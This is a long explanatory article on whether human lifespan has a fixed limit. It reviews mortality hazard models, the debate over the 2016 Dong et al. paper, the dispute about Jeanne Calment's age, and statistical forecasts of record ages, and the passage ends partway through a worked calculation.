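# Does human lifespan have a fixed biological limit?

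## What a limit to human lifespan could mean

Demographers, statisticians and biologists disagree about whether human lifespan has a fixed biological limit, an age beyond which nobody can live. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 at 122. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, concluded from the ages of the oldest people to die each year that the maximum is "fixed and subject to natural constraints". Two years later, Barbi and colleagues studied Italians aged 105 and over, found that their risk of death had stopped rising with age, and doubted that any limit was yet evident.

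Researchers still defend both positions. In *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*, Robben and Kleinow (2026) found a finite maximum age for Belgium and the Netherlands, with median estimates of 117.6 and 117.7 years. In *Rescheduled, not redefined*, Patricio and Missov (2026) found support in twelve populations for a levelling-off in the risk of death, though they did not estimate a maximum lifespan. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they have used the word "limit" for different things.

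### Four quantities that people confuse

Life expectancy is the average age at death that a population would have at given death rates. Deaths in infancy lower this average heavily, so it can rise a lot when fewer infants die, even if nobody reaches a greater age than before. Wilmoth's demographic review from the 1990s, *In Search of Limits*, put life expectancy at around 25 years in early human populations and around 80 in Japan at the time.

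The maximum reported age at death is the age of the oldest person recorded as dying in a given year. Because it depends on one person, an exceptionally long life or a false birth date can change it. It also tends to rise gradually as more people reach great ages, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

An endpoint is the age at which the probability of survival becomes exactly zero, if such an age exists. An effective limit is the age at which the probability of survival falls below a small threshold that the researcher chooses. Researchers can't read either age directly from death records, so they infer it from a model of how the risk of death changes with age. Their estimates depend a good deal on which model they choose.

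In everyday usage, "life span" can mean either one person's age at death or the greatest age possible for a species. Wilmoth complained of this "habitual vagueness".

### Which risks of death produce an endpoint

The hazard, which demographers also call the force of mortality, is the risk of dying at a given age among those who have reached it, expressed as a rate:

h(x) = f(x) / S(x)

Here S(x) is the share of the original group still alive at age x, and f(x) is the rate at which members of that group die at that age. A hazard is a rate, not a probability. If the hazard stays at h per year, the share of people who survive the year is e^(−h). This share is above zero for any finite hazard, so no finite hazard makes death within the year certain. A hazard of 0.7 leaves about half of the people alive, and a hazard of 1 leaves 37%.

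In 1825 the London actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed a regularity in the life tables of his day. The Gompertz law, in the modern notation that Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, uses, is that the hazard grows exponentially in adult life:

h(x) = a·e^(bx)

The constant a sets the level of the hazard, and b sets how fast it rises. In the human populations that Kirkwood reviews, the hazard after mid-life doubles about every eight years.

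A mortality plateau is a level stretch of the hazard at extreme ages:

h(x) = c, for every x above some age

Death rates can plateau even if individuals keep ageing. In the model that Patricio and Missov use, frail people die sooner and leave an increasingly robust group behind, so the group's average risk of death can level off while each person's own risk keeps rising.

To see which of these hazards leads to an endpoint, add up the hazard over all ages from birth to x and call the total H(x). Survival then follows directly:

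S(x) = e^(−H(x))

This expression shrinks as H(x) grows, but it equals zero only if H(x) is infinite. If the hazard stays below some ceiling, however high, its total over a finite number of years is also finite. So lifespan has a finite endpoint only if the hazard rises to infinity by some finite age, and does so fast enough to make the total infinite too. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021) explain this in their review of the statistics, *Is there a cap on longevity?*

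A simple hazard of this kind is h(x) = k/(ω − x), where ω is the endpoint. As x closes in on ω the denominator goes to zero and the hazard explodes. Robben and Kleinow fitted a curve of this form to people who had reached 100. With their Belgian estimates, k is about 7.4, and for an endpoint of 117.6 the hazard works out at roughly 0.4 at age 100, 1 at 110 and 12 at 117. (Their 117.6 is a median across social groups. They put the endpoint at 115.6 for native Belgian widows living in institutions at 100, and at 120.7 for those living alone. In a mixed population the endpoint belongs to the most robust members, so the median is not an age by which everyone has died.)

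The Gompertz hazard, a·e^(bx), also grows without bound, but it is finite at every finite age x. The cumulative hazard up to any such age, even 150 or 500, is also finite, so the probability of surviving to that age is above zero. Fries (1980), in *Aging, natural death, and the compression of morbidity*, mistakenly held that the exponential rise "ensures a finite life span". Wilmoth corrected this mistake in the 1990s, and Belzile and colleagues found it again in a paper from 2020.

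### A coin toss every year after 110

A plateau is the easiest case to work through. *Human life is unlimited – but short* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) studied 566 supercentenarians, people who have reached 110. The data came from the International Database on Longevity, the main research collection of validated ages at death above 105 or 110. Validation means checking a claimed age against birth, census, marriage and death records that can be tied to the same person. The paper estimated that 47% of supercentenarians survive each further year (95% confidence interval 44% to 50%) and detected no change in that figure with age.

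Their estimate depends on a correction for truncation, the exclusion of people whose deaths fall outside a dataset's dates or ages. The curve they fitted to the Japanese deaths had an endpoint of 116.0 years without the correction and no endpoint with it.

If the 47% is rounded up to one in two, survival after 110 is like tossing a fair coin each year. Of 1,000 people aged 110, about 500 reach 111, about 250 reach 112, and about one reaches 120. A 110-year-old's chance of reaching 130, which takes twenty heads in a row, is about one in a million, and the chance of reaching 150, which takes forty, is just under one in a trillion. The yearly odds stay the same at every age, so anyone who reached 149 would still have an even chance of reaching 150. The model therefore has an effective limit, but no age at which the chance of surviving another year is zero.

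Gompertz had made the same argument in 1825 in *On the Nature of the Function Expressive of the Law of Human Mortality*. In one of his tables, about a quarter of the survivors died each year between 92 and 99. If that rate held for ever, he wrote, there would be "no positive limit to a person's age". But he also calculated odds of more than a million to one that none of three million people aged 92 would reach 192. Later writers often missed his further conclusion that the absence of any very great age from the historical record would not prove there was a limit, even if the risk of death kept rising.

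The table below compares survival from age 110 under three assumptions about the risk of death. The plateau case keeps the yearly chance of dying at 50%. The Gompertz case starts from the same risk at 110 and doubles it every eight years. The last case uses the Belgian curve, with its endpoint at age 117.6.

| Hazard after 110 | Chance of reaching 120 | Chance of reaching 130 | Age that one in a million reach | Endpoint |
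|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 130 | none |
| Gompertz | about 1 in 60,000 | about 1 in 15 quadrillion | 121.6 | none |
| Rising to infinity | zero | zero | 116.4 | 117.6 |

The Gompertz model, in which the risk of death keeps rising exponentially with age, has no fixed endpoint, but in practice its predictions are much closer to those of a model with an endpoint than to those of a model in which the risk levels off. Whether an endpoint exists therefore matters little for predicting how long anyone is likely to live, and how the risk of death changes between ages 110 and 125 matters far more.

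### What the 2016 paper claimed

Rootzén and Zholud complained that Dong and colleagues had declared a limit without defining one. The same researchers replied in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018). They proposed to reserve "limit" for the age at which the chance of survival is exactly zero, and to use "effective limit" for the age at which it drops below a stated threshold. They argued that only the effective limit matters in practice. They wrote that calling life unlimited because there is always a 47% chance of surviving another year is like calling roulette winnings unlimited because a bet on black can always double your money.

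They also said that a hard limit, an age at which death is certain, "was never part of our original paper". They said the 2016 "limit" meant that the yearly maximum age at death had stopped rising at around 115. From this they had calculated that the chance of anyone dying over the age of 125 in a given year was less than 1 in 10,000.

The 2016 paper supports Dong and colleagues on this narrow point. They gave age 125 a small probability, did not claim that it was zero, and accepted that there was "no scientific reason" why efforts to extend life further could not succeed. But they introduced the calculation as a way to approximate "the absolute limit of human lifespan", and they used "fixed", "natural limit" and "absolute limit" within three pages without defining them, so a reader will reasonably think they meant an age that no one can pass. The version of the press release carried by Medical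 Xpress (2016) went further, giving 125 as the absolute limit before restating it as a probability. The version from Albert Einstein College of Medicine, *Maximum human lifespan has already been reached, Einstein researchers conclude*, gives only the probability. Vijg told a reporter that "Humans will never get older than 115", according to West Hawaii Today's *What's the longest humans can live?*. That contradicts his own paper, in which 115 is roughly the average around which the yearly maximum fluctuates, so the maximum should exceed 115 in some years.

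A more basic problem with calling the limit "fixed" is that, according to Milholland and colleagues, an effective limit depends on the size of the population and the chance of survival at each age. If surviving each year after 110 is like a fair coin toss, every doubling in the number of people who reach 110 raises the group's effective limit by about a year, although nobody's chance of survival has improved. Rootzén and Zholud projected either about 3,000 or about 18,700 deaths of supercentenarians in western Europe, North America and Japan between 2018 and 2042, depending on how the recent growth continues. At those odds, the chance that at least one of them reaches 130 would be about 0.3% in the smaller group and 1.8% in the larger. Milholland and colleagues concede that the 2016 paper rested on a "tacit assumption" that the population would not greatly increase.

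An effective limit means little unless it specifies whose chance of reaching an age it describes, over what period, and how low that chance must be. The 1 in 10,000 figure for age 125 is the chance that anyone in the world reaches that age in a single year, while the one in a million figure for age 130 is the chance that one person who has already reached 110 lives that long. Neither number is wrong, but they shouldn't be compared as rival estimates of the same limit.

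### The dispute before 2016

Claims about average and maximum lifespan were already being mixed together in 1980, when Fries wrote that the maximum life span had not increased and calculated an "ideal average life span" of approximately 85 years. He took the expected age at death of people who had already reached various ages and extended the trends forward. Expected age at death was rising faster for the young than for the old, so the lines eventually met, which for the United States happened around 2045 at about 85. Wilmoth objected that there was nothing in the data to suggest why the lines should stay straight until they met and then suddenly go flat. They could just as well curve toward one another and never meet.

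Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, writing ten years after Fries, calculated the effect of various hypothetical falls in death rates and concluded that life expectancy at birth would not exceed 85 years. Like Fries's 85, this is a limit on the average lifespan, not the maximum, and a population with an average of 85 can include people of 110. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) confuses the two when it describes Fries as having proposed "a fixed maximum lifespan near 85 years". A maximum of 85 cannot be right, because the Belgian registers that Robben and Kleinow used contain 629,480 people aged 90 or over between 1995 and 2022.

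Fries, like Olshansky's group, also believed in a biological maximum, and both argued for it by saying that the age of the oldest people had not risen. Better records showed that claim to be wrong. Using Sweden's unusually long and reliable records, Wilmoth and colleagues reported in 2000 that the maximum reported age at death there had risen from about 101 years in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s.

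A rising record age does not rule out a limit, because the limit may be higher than any age yet reached. Part of any rise also comes from there being more old people who could set a record. Wilmoth thought the useful question was whether a limit was "presently in sight", because nobody could test a claim about one far beyond experience. He reasoned that if a limit were near, record ages should rise more slowly as they approached it. In the 1990s he saw no sign of slowing. Dong and colleagues, who had data on later deaths, reported that the rise had stopped.

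## The oldest person to die each year, and the case of Jeanne Calment

Dong and colleagues first used death rates from 41 countries and territories to study survival from age 70 upwards. The share of people surviving to each age had grown since 1900, fastest at around 100 and much more slowly beyond that. The age with the fastest growth rose for most of the century and seemed to level off around 1980, and 72 of 82 series (men and women counted separately) showed some sign of a plateau. But a series counted as levelling off if it met any one of four conditions, one of which was only that it rose faster in its first half than in its second. A straight upward line with random noise would meet that condition half the time, so 72 out of 82 is weaker evidence than it looks. Dong and colleagues wrote that these findings "suggest, but do not prove" a natural limit.

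Their second step caused most of the argument. From 534 supercentenarians who died in France, Japan, the UK and the US between 1968 and 2006, they took the oldest person to die each year. That person's age at death rose by 0.15 years per year until 1994, then fell by 0.28 years per year from 1995. The fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.27). If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about a quarter of the time. The ages of the second- to fifth-oldest people to die each year followed the same pattern. The Gerontology Research Group, which validates extreme ages, keeps a worldwide list that also showed a rise until 1994 and no significant change from 1995 to 2015.

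In the third step, they estimated the plateau at 114.9 years (95% confidence interval 113.1 to 116.7) and calculated the odds against anyone living past 125.

### Twelve data points

*Nature*, which had published the paper, printed five critiques in June 2017, each with a reply. According to Medical News Today, the journal had first rejected the paper and later invited a revision, and two of its reviewers said they had not examined the statistics in detail. One of them was Jean-Marie Robine, a French demographer who had helped validate Calment's age.

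Brown, Albers and Ritchie (2017), in *Contesting the evidence for limited human lifespan*, objected first to the choice of 1995. Dong's group had picked the year by looking at the graph, then used the same data to test whether the trend changed there. Almost any wobbly series will show a break if the researcher first looks for the best place to put one. Jan Vijg, senior author on Dong's paper, replied by citing the statistician F. J. Anscombe, who advised in 1973 that researchers should study graphs as well as calculations. Graphs can help researchers choose a model, but the same data can't then test that model fairly. Dong's group gave a better answer in a separate exchange with the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. In *"Best-Guess" MRAD Provides Robust Evidence for a Limit to Human Lifespan* (2017), where MRAD stands for maximum reported age at death, they fitted a bent line to figures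 that de Grey had supplied. The bend again fell in the mid-1990s, and the bent line fitted better than a straight one.

The small sample is harder to defend. The database held 534 people, but the regressions used only the oldest person to die each year, which left 21 points before the split and 12 after it. The published fit implies a 95% confidence interval for the later slope of roughly −0.8 to +0.25 years per year. The earlier rise of 0.15 lies inside that range, so the later years alone cannot show that the rise had stopped. In *Maximum human lifespan could far exceed 115 years* (Devlin, 2017), Vijg said that very old people are few and "That's kind of the point, isn't it?" But having so few people to study is a reason to be less confident about the trend.

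Dong's group had fitted a flattening curve to the average age at death of supercentenarians. Brown and colleagues also found that a rising straight line fitted about as well on one standard measure and slightly better on another.

Calment died in 1997, near the start of the second period, so her 122 years raise the left-hand end of that period's trend line and tilt it downwards. With her true age, the slopes before and after the split differ significantly (p = .02). When Brown and colleagues reset her age to 114, the most common value, the difference was no longer significant (p = .09). That doesn't show there was no break, and the difference between the two p-values is modest. Their other test casts more doubt on the break, because the second line would have sloped upwards if she had been born seven years later and died at the same age in 2004.

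Adam Lenart and James Vaupel pointed out that the database did not cover all four countries for the whole period. When a country drops out, the maximum age tends to fall even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. Vijg's group answered that the worldwide list gave the same result, but many people appear in both. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, also reported rounding errors and mishandled zeros in the 2016 analysis, and found no fixed limit after correcting them.

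### How a plateau can appear without a limit

In *Many possible maximum lifespan trajectories*, Hughes and Hekimi (2017) argued that random variation can produce plateaus like this one. In an interview with Time, Hekimi compared the yearly maximum to throwing a die several times a year, where some years come out low and others high, and a short run of years can look flat. In one trajectory he thought compatible with the data, the oldest person reaches 150 by 2300, which mostly shows how little the data rule out. Vijg replied that his own model fitted better.

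*Is there evidence for a limit to human lifespan?* (Rozing, Kirkwood and Westendorp, 2017) makes a similar point with Olympic long-jump results. The winning distances improve and then decline if the data are split at 1991, when the world record was last broken, but show a significant rise if the data are not split. Vijg replied that the long jump does have a mechanical limit, which may well be true but doesn't answer the statistical objection.

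The yearly maximum also depends on how many people reach 110. Suppose the hazard after 110 is a constant λ per year. Among N people, the first death comes after 1/(Nλ) years on average, the next after a further 1/((N − 1)λ), and so on until the last survivor, who lives another 1/λ alone. The expected age of the oldest is therefore

110 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / λ

Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, estimated λ at 0.733, which means that about 48% survive each year. At that rate, the oldest of 5 people dies at 113.1 on average, the oldest of 20 at 114.9 and the oldest of 80 at 116.8. Dong and colleagues reported a plateau at 114.9. Their database averaged about 14 deaths a year, and one with about 20 would produce an average maximum near 114.9 even if lifespan had no limit. The maximum in single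 years would vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.7 years, as much as the earlier trend had added in over a decade. The number of people would have to double roughly every six years to keep the maximum rising by 0.15 years per year.

The same model also explains the paper's finding that the average age at death of supercentenarians had not risen since 1968. If the hazard is constant, that average stays at about 111.4 however many people reach 110. A flat average suggests that survival after 110 has not improved, but it does not show that lifespan has a limit.

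Vijg drew the opposite conclusion from the growing number of old people. He told Scientific American that this growth should have produced more people like Calment in recent years, but had not. He is right that it should raise the maximum age at death, but the rise would be slow, and twelve years of noisy data are too few to show whether it has happened.

Joop de Beer, Anastasios Bardoutsos and Fanny Janssen calculated that a Japanese woman of 85 had a 1 in 450,000 chance of reaching 118. Japan had slightly more than 450,000 women of that age, so the expected number to reach 118 is just over one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If survival past 100 also improves, they expected someone to reach 125 by 2070, according to the University of Groningen's *Maximum lifespan may increase to 125 years* (2017). Vijg's group questioned their model and added that there was no contradiction,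 because outliers above 115 were always possible. But the two groups' odds for reaching 125 do contradict each other. Vijg's group put the chance below 1 in 10,000 a year, which is less than about 1 in 200 over fifty years, while the Dutch group expected someone to reach that age in that time.

### The record since 1997

Deaths in the ten years since the paper came out now allow a test on new data. These are the nine highest validated ages at death since the start of 1997, along with the age of the oldest living person.

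| Person | Country | Year of death | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeanne Calment | France | 1997 | 122 years, 164 days |
| Kane Tanaka | Japan | 2022 | 119 years, 107 days |
| Sarah Knauss | United States | 1999 | 119 years, 97 days |
| Lucile Randon | France | 2023 | 118 years, 340 days |
| Nabi Tajima | Japan | 2018 | 117 years, 260 days |
| Marie-Louise Meilleur | Canada | 1998 | 117 years, 230 days |
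| Violet Brown | Jamaica | 2017 | 117 years, 189 days |
| Maria Branyas | Spain | 2024 | 117 years, 168 days |
| Emma Morano | Italy | 2017 | 117 years, 137 days |
| Ethel Caterham | United Kingdom | living | 117 years, 106 days on 5 December 2026 |

None of the nine died between 2000 and 2016, so Dong and colleagues were describing a real lull. Six have died since. On the worldwide list, the oldest person to die each year was about 116.1 on average from 1995 to 2015 and about 117.4 from 2017 to 2025. In the later period, the maximum was below 116 only in 2020. This is evidence against a maximum that fluctuates around 115, but it is not conclusive, because nine data points are even fewer than twelve and validators have been finding cases in more countries.

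Still, nobody else has come within three years of Calment's age at death. Caterham, who turned 117 in August, is the first Briton to reach that age, according to CP24's *World's oldest person Ethel Caterham celebrates 117th birthday* (2026). She would have to live until February 2032 to take the record. Her chance of doing so is about 2% at Pearce and Raftery's survival rate.

### Forecasts of future records

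Pearce and Raftery put the chance that someone will break Calment's record by 2100 at more than 99%. They estimated an 89% chance that someone will reach 126 by then, a 44% chance for 128 and a 13% chance for 130. They estimated the constant hazard of death from 1,119 supercentenarians in 13 countries, projected how many people in those countries would reach 110 by 2080, and simulated the oldest age at death, allowing for uncertainty in both the hazard and the projection.

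Their percentages imply that roughly 300,000 people will reach 110, far more than the database has ever held. Even if only 30,000 do, the same formula gives about a 96% chance of a new record. The forecast is much more sensitive to the assumed hazard. If the risk of death after 110 instead followed the Gompertz case in the earlier table, the chance that any of 300,000 people would outlive Calment would be only about 5%. Pearce and Raftery found no evidence against a constant hazard, but their yearly survival figures become erratic past 113 because so few people are left. The forecast therefore extends a rate observed mainly between 110 and 113 to ages that nobody has reached.

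McCarthy and Wang (2023) explain the lull differently in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*. They followed people in 19 countries by year of birth and fitted the Gompertz law to their death rates between ages 50 and 100. In most generations born before 1900, they found compression: deaths in early old age became rarer, but the risk of death then rose more steeply with age, so it reached extreme levels at about the same age as before. For people born between about 1910 and 1950, the whole curve of death risk by age appears to be shifting to later ages, in some countries by as much as ten years. Anyone who could have reached 122 before 2021 was born before 1899, too early to benefit from this shift.

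On this account, the records stalled because of when the oldest people were born, and they could rise significantly by 2060. McCarthy and Wang estimated a 95% chance that the last surviving Swedish woman born in 1950 will die between the ages of 117.1 and 125.5. But for that range they assumed that the hazard of death levels off at two-thirds per year, and raising that level to 1 lowered the estimates for the United States by as much as four years. They also assumed that the risk of death for the people who could set new records, now mostly in their seventies to nineties, won't start to climb faster than it did in earlier generations.

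### Was Jeanne Calment really 122?

Records from Arles, in southern France, document Jeanne Calment's birth on 21 February 1875 and her marriage to Fernand Calment in 1896. They had one child, Yvonne, who was born in 1898 and, according to the records, died in 1934. According to census records, Jeanne outlived both her daughter and her grandson. The researchers who validated her age also interviewed her. The question is whether the woman who died in 1997 was the Jeanne Calment born in 1875. The birth record is not really in dispute, but it cannot settle that question.

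In *Evidence that Jeanne Calment died in 1934*, the Russian mathematician Nikolay Zak (2019) revived an older suggestion that Calment and her daughter Yvonne had swapped identities. He thinks Jeanne died in 1934 at 58, the family reported the death as Yvonne's, and Yvonne lived as her mother until her own death at 99. He pointed to contradictions in Calment's interviews, biographies, photographs and documents.

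Zak had come to the case through statistics. Valery Novoselov, the gerontologist who recruited him, told Tax Notes (2019) that Zak's models implied that "Jeanne as a phenomenon should not exist". Whether that is so depends on how the risk of death changes after 110. The chance that at least one of 1,119 supercentenarians reaches Calment's age is about one in nine with Pearce and Raftery's constant rate, but about 1 in 5,000 with the Gompertz hazard, which rises with age. (Fewer people had reached 110 when she died, so both chances were smaller at the time.) Her age is a reason for suspicion only to someone who already believes that the risk keeps rising after 110, which is in dispute.

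Zak suggested that Yvonne's motive may have been to avoid inheritance tax, according to Pearson (2019), *Report doubts age of world's oldest ever person*. But Fernand Calment lived until 1942. For the theory to be true, he would have had to pass off his daughter as his wife for eight years, and Yvonne's husband and son would have had to go along with it. Robine rejected the theory because so many people would have had to lie, according to Connecticut Public's *Researchers Question The Identity Of France's Oldest Person* (2019).

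Robine and colleagues published a full rebuttal later that year, defending the original account, in which Yvonne died of tuberculosis. They also used a mathematical model to argue that a person could live to 122, and the University of Montpellier reported that the model suggested more people would live past 120 in future. The model is evidence against the claim that nobody could have lived that long, but it can't establish Calment's identity.

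Zak and Gibbs (2020) tried to weigh the evidence numerically in *A Bayesian assessment of the longevity of Jeanne Calment*. Their method starts with the odds of a swap before considering the clues, then multiplies those odds, for each clue, by how much more likely that clue would be with a swap than without one. Ten independent clues, each judged twice as likely under a swap, would multiply the odds by about 1,000. The method is sound, but the answer depends on personal judgements about each clue, and clues that share an innocent explanation should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Zak and Gibbs have since analysed recordings of Calment's interviews, released in 2022, and still argue for a swap. Pearce and Raftery judged the evidence against her record "not strong", and the original account is more likely given how many people a swap would have had to involve.

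A blood test could probably settle the question. Jeanne and Fernand were second cousins, so their daughter should have more stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies than Jeanne would. Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, offer another check because the two women were born 23 years apart. *Centenarian clocks* (2023) reports that a sample of Calment's blood is in storage but that the terms of her consent have so far prevented anyone from analysing it. In September 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today* (Saunders, 2026) still listed her as the oldest verified person ever.

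If Calment's record were rejected, the post-1995 decline reported by Dong and colleagues would lose much of its slope, but their data would also no longer include the one person who lived more than seven years beyond their plateau. Their critics would lose the only validated case of someone living past 120, which is the best support for Vaupel's view that any limit lies above that age. Pearce and Raftery's forecasts would hardly change, because their results were much the same with and without her. The current record would date from 2022 instead of 1997, and would belong to Kane Tanaka, who beat Sarah Knauss's 1999 mark by ten days.

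## Whether the risk of death stops rising after 105

Researchers who study the risk of death after 105 can use data on everyone who reaches that age, which gives them thousands of data points, rather than just the oldest person to die each year. In *The Plateau of Human Mortality*, Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018) followed every resident of Italy aged 105 or over between the start of 2009 and the end of 2015. The study covered 3,836 people born between 1896 and 1910, only 463 of them men. By the end of the study, 2,883 had died.

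The researchers compared a model in which the hazard stays constant after 105 with one in which it follows the Gompertz law with slope b. They estimated b at 0.013, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.017, so they could not distinguish it from zero. Among Italian women born in 1904, the slope between ages 65 and 80 had been 0.103. The hazard doubles in under seven years at that slope, but would take more than fifty years to double at 0.013. Under the constant model, the estimated risk of dying within a year was 47.5%.

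The true slope may not be zero, even though the estimate can't be distinguished from zero. The estimate and its standard error imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.046. That easily rules out a continuation of the earlier rise, but not a slower one in which the hazard doubles every 15 years. The study is also mostly about ages 105 to 108, because 90% of the time these people were observed came before age 108.

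Barbi and colleagues also found that the hazard fell by about 2% with each later year of birth. They took this as a sign that longevity is still increasing and that a limit, "if any, has not been reached". In *Human mortality at extreme age* (2021), Belzile, Davison and colleagues reanalysed the Italian records alongside new French ones and found no effect of birth year above 108. The improvement seems limited to ages 105 to 107. They also found that the hazard was still rising at those ages, and that a constant hazard described the data well only from about 108. By that age, 415 Italians and about 1,200 French people remained in the data.

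### How far a plateau would let people live

Beltrán-Sánchez, Austad and Finch (2018), in *Comment on "The plateau of human mortality"*, accepted the plateau and calculated how long people could live if it held. The last survivor of 3,373 women aged 105, the number in the Italian study, would die at about 118. Starting with ten times as many women would raise that age by less than four years. More than 4 trillion people would have to reach 105 for an even chance that one of them reaches 150. They concluded that lifespans cannot go much beyond 122 unless medicine changes the basic biology of ageing.

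Their arithmetic is right, but how far the maximum age rises depends on how many people reach 105. Their table gives a maximum age of about 125 if 337,000 women reach 105, and about 129 if 3.4 million do. Pearce and Raftery's forecast implies that about 300,000 people will reach 110 this century. At the Italian death rate, several million people would have to reach 105 for that to happen.

### Evidence that the risk keeps rising

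Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova doubt that there is a plateau. In 2010 Jutta Gampe found a constant risk of death up to age 114 in the International Database on Longevity. Barbi and colleagues acknowledge that in 2017 the Gavrilovs and a third researcher, using different methods on the same database, found that the risk kept rising exponentially beyond 110. The Gavrilovs' explanation for the apparent levelling is the title of their 2019 paper, *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. According to Discover's *Humans May Have a Limited Lifespan*, Gavrilova found in 2020 that death rates climbed much more steeply after 113 than before. If that held up, it would be strong evidence against a plateau, but only about 11% of people who reach 110 live to 113, so data beyond that age are scarce.

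The records for England and Wales give the Gavrilovs some support. When Belzile and colleagues started from age 108, a rising hazard fitted clearly better than a constant one (p = 0.004). The advantage disappeared when they started from 109 (p = 0.20) and partly returned from 110 (p = 0.07), though that last sample had only 85 people.

### Calculating an endpoint

Neither model in the Italian study can produce an endpoint, because both keep the hazard finite at every age. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, allows for one. The researcher chooses a threshold age u, sets aside everyone who died younger, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the years that people lived beyond it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and the hazard t years past the threshold is

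h(t) = 1 / (σ + ξt)

If ξ is zero, the hazard is constant at 1/σ. If ξ is positive, the hazard falls with age. If ξ is negative, the denominator shrinks to zero and the hazard rises to infinity at

endpoint = u − σ/ξ

Robben and Kleinow use the same curve for Belgium, in different notation. For Japanese people over 110, Belzile and colleagues estimated a scale of 1.546 and a shape of −0.108, which puts the endpoint at 110 + 1.546/0.108, or 124.3 years. On this curve the hazard is 0.65 at 110, about 2.1 at 120 and about 29 at 124, and a 110-year-old has about a 1 in 66,000 chance of reaching 120. A Gompertz hazard that starts at the same level and doubles every seven years has no endpoint, but it gives almost the same chance, about 1 in 63,000.

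The estimated endpoint is unstable when the shape is close to zero, because calculating it involves dividing by the shape. With the same scale, a shape of −0.05 puts the endpoint at 141, a shape of −0.02 puts it at 187, and a shape of zero gives no endpoint. For the 241 French supercentenarians, the estimated shape was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.08, which is large enough to allow for either a limit in the 120s or no limit. Belzile and colleagues also simulated 10,000 datasets with a known endpoint of 124.3 and found that the estimates tended to be too low.

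### Why Dutch data gave a limit and validated data gave none

Einmahl and colleagues applied extreme value theory to about 285,000 Dutch residents who died at 92 or older between 1986 and 2015, and concluded that human lifespan has a finite limit. The limits they estimated for each year averaged 114 for men and 116 for women and never exceeded 125. Rootzén and Zholud applied the same theory to people whose ages of 110 or more had been validated, and found no finite limit.

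Much of the disagreement comes from the starting age. Nearly everyone accepts that the risk of death rises until about 105, and 97% of the Dutch group died at 101 or younger. The fitted curve therefore describes the rise through the nineties, and the endpoint formula extends that rise to ages where it may no longer apply.

Fitting an extreme value curve can produce an endpoint where none exists. Suppose the true hazard follows the Gompertz law, and a researcher matches the curve to the hazard's level and slope at some age. The curve's endpoint always lies 1/b years after that age, where b is the Gompertz growth rate. If b is 0.103, that is about ten years, so matching at 95 gives an endpoint near 105 and matching at 105 gives one near 115. Real fits use all the deaths above the threshold, so the endpoint doesn't shift as regularly, but Belzile and colleagues found a similar pattern in the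 Dutch data. As they raised the starting age, the estimated shape parameter rose steadily towards zero. When they started from 105, the 95% confidence interval for the endpoint had no upper bound.

Truncation biased the Dutch result in the same direction, because Einmahl and colleagues grouped people by year of death and did not correct for truncation. More people reach old age in each successive generation, so the 95-year-olds who died in 2010 came from a larger group of survivors than the 110-year-olds who died that year. Survival to the oldest ages therefore looks rarer than it would within a single generation, and the risk of death at those ages looks too high.

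The two studies also differ in validation, since nobody had individually checked the Dutch ages. Overstated ages tend to make the hazard look lower at the oldest ages, so the lack of checking probably made a limit harder rather than easier to find.

### Objections to the constant hazard

Milholland and colleagues objected that Rootzén and Zholud had assumed what they needed to show. Rootzén and Zholud's test starts by assuming a constant risk of death and looks for evidence against it, but finding none does not prove that the risk is constant. Because mortality rises throughout adult life, Milholland's group thought it more natural to start by assuming that the rise continues. They also pointed out that the Gerontology Research Group's worldwide list contradicts a constant risk. Rootzén and Zholud had excluded that list because it has no clear plan for collecting cases and probably doesn't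 cover all ages equally.

Milholland and colleagues also cited other extreme value studies that found limits. One used 46,666 Belgians who died at 95 or older and put the limit at 115 for men and 123 for women. Milholland's group argued that the nine people over 115 mentioned by Rootzén and Zholud could not outweigh more than 300,000 deaths in the opposing studies. This argument is weak because most of those deaths occurred at ages too young to show how the risk of death changes at 115.

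The objection about the starting assumption is sound, but Belzile and colleagues' study of Italy and France partly answers it. They calculated that the combined Italian, French and international data would have a 99% chance of revealing a limit at age 125, an 88% chance at 130 and a 72% chance at 135. Failing to find a limit is therefore good evidence against one below about 130, but weaker evidence against higher ones. It also doesn't rule out a risk of death that keeps rising slowly forever without producing a limit.

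A statistical review by Belzile and colleagues combined data from Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and the International Database on Longevity and estimated the endpoint from three starting ages.

| Starting age | Estimated endpoint | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | about 131 to 143 |
| 108 | about 147 | about 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | above 180, if there is one | about 131 to no upper bound |

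The estimate fitted from age 105 looks the most precise because it uses the most people, but it is probably too low because it includes ages when the hazard is still rising. The same objection applies even more strongly to Robben and Kleinow's endpoints near 118, which they fitted from age 100. Starting from 110 avoids the problem but leaves too few people to distinguish a very high limit from no limit. Even the lower bounds assume that the curve holds at ages nobody has reached.

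### How rare errors can create a false plateau

All these estimates assume that nearly all recorded ages are correct. Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, argued that errors too rare to matter at 50 or 65 could create the whole plateau. Someone whose recorded age is ten years too high is more likely to survive than people who really are that age. As the people with correct records die, the share with overstated ages grows.

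The Italian values for ages 65 to 80 show how quickly this happens. Take a hazard of 0.015 at 65 that rises with a slope of 0.103, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 people recorded as 65 are really 55. The chance of surviving from true age a to true age b is

exp(−[h(b) − h(a)] / 0.103)

A correctly recorded person has to survive from 65 to 105, and a misrecorded one only from 55 to 95.

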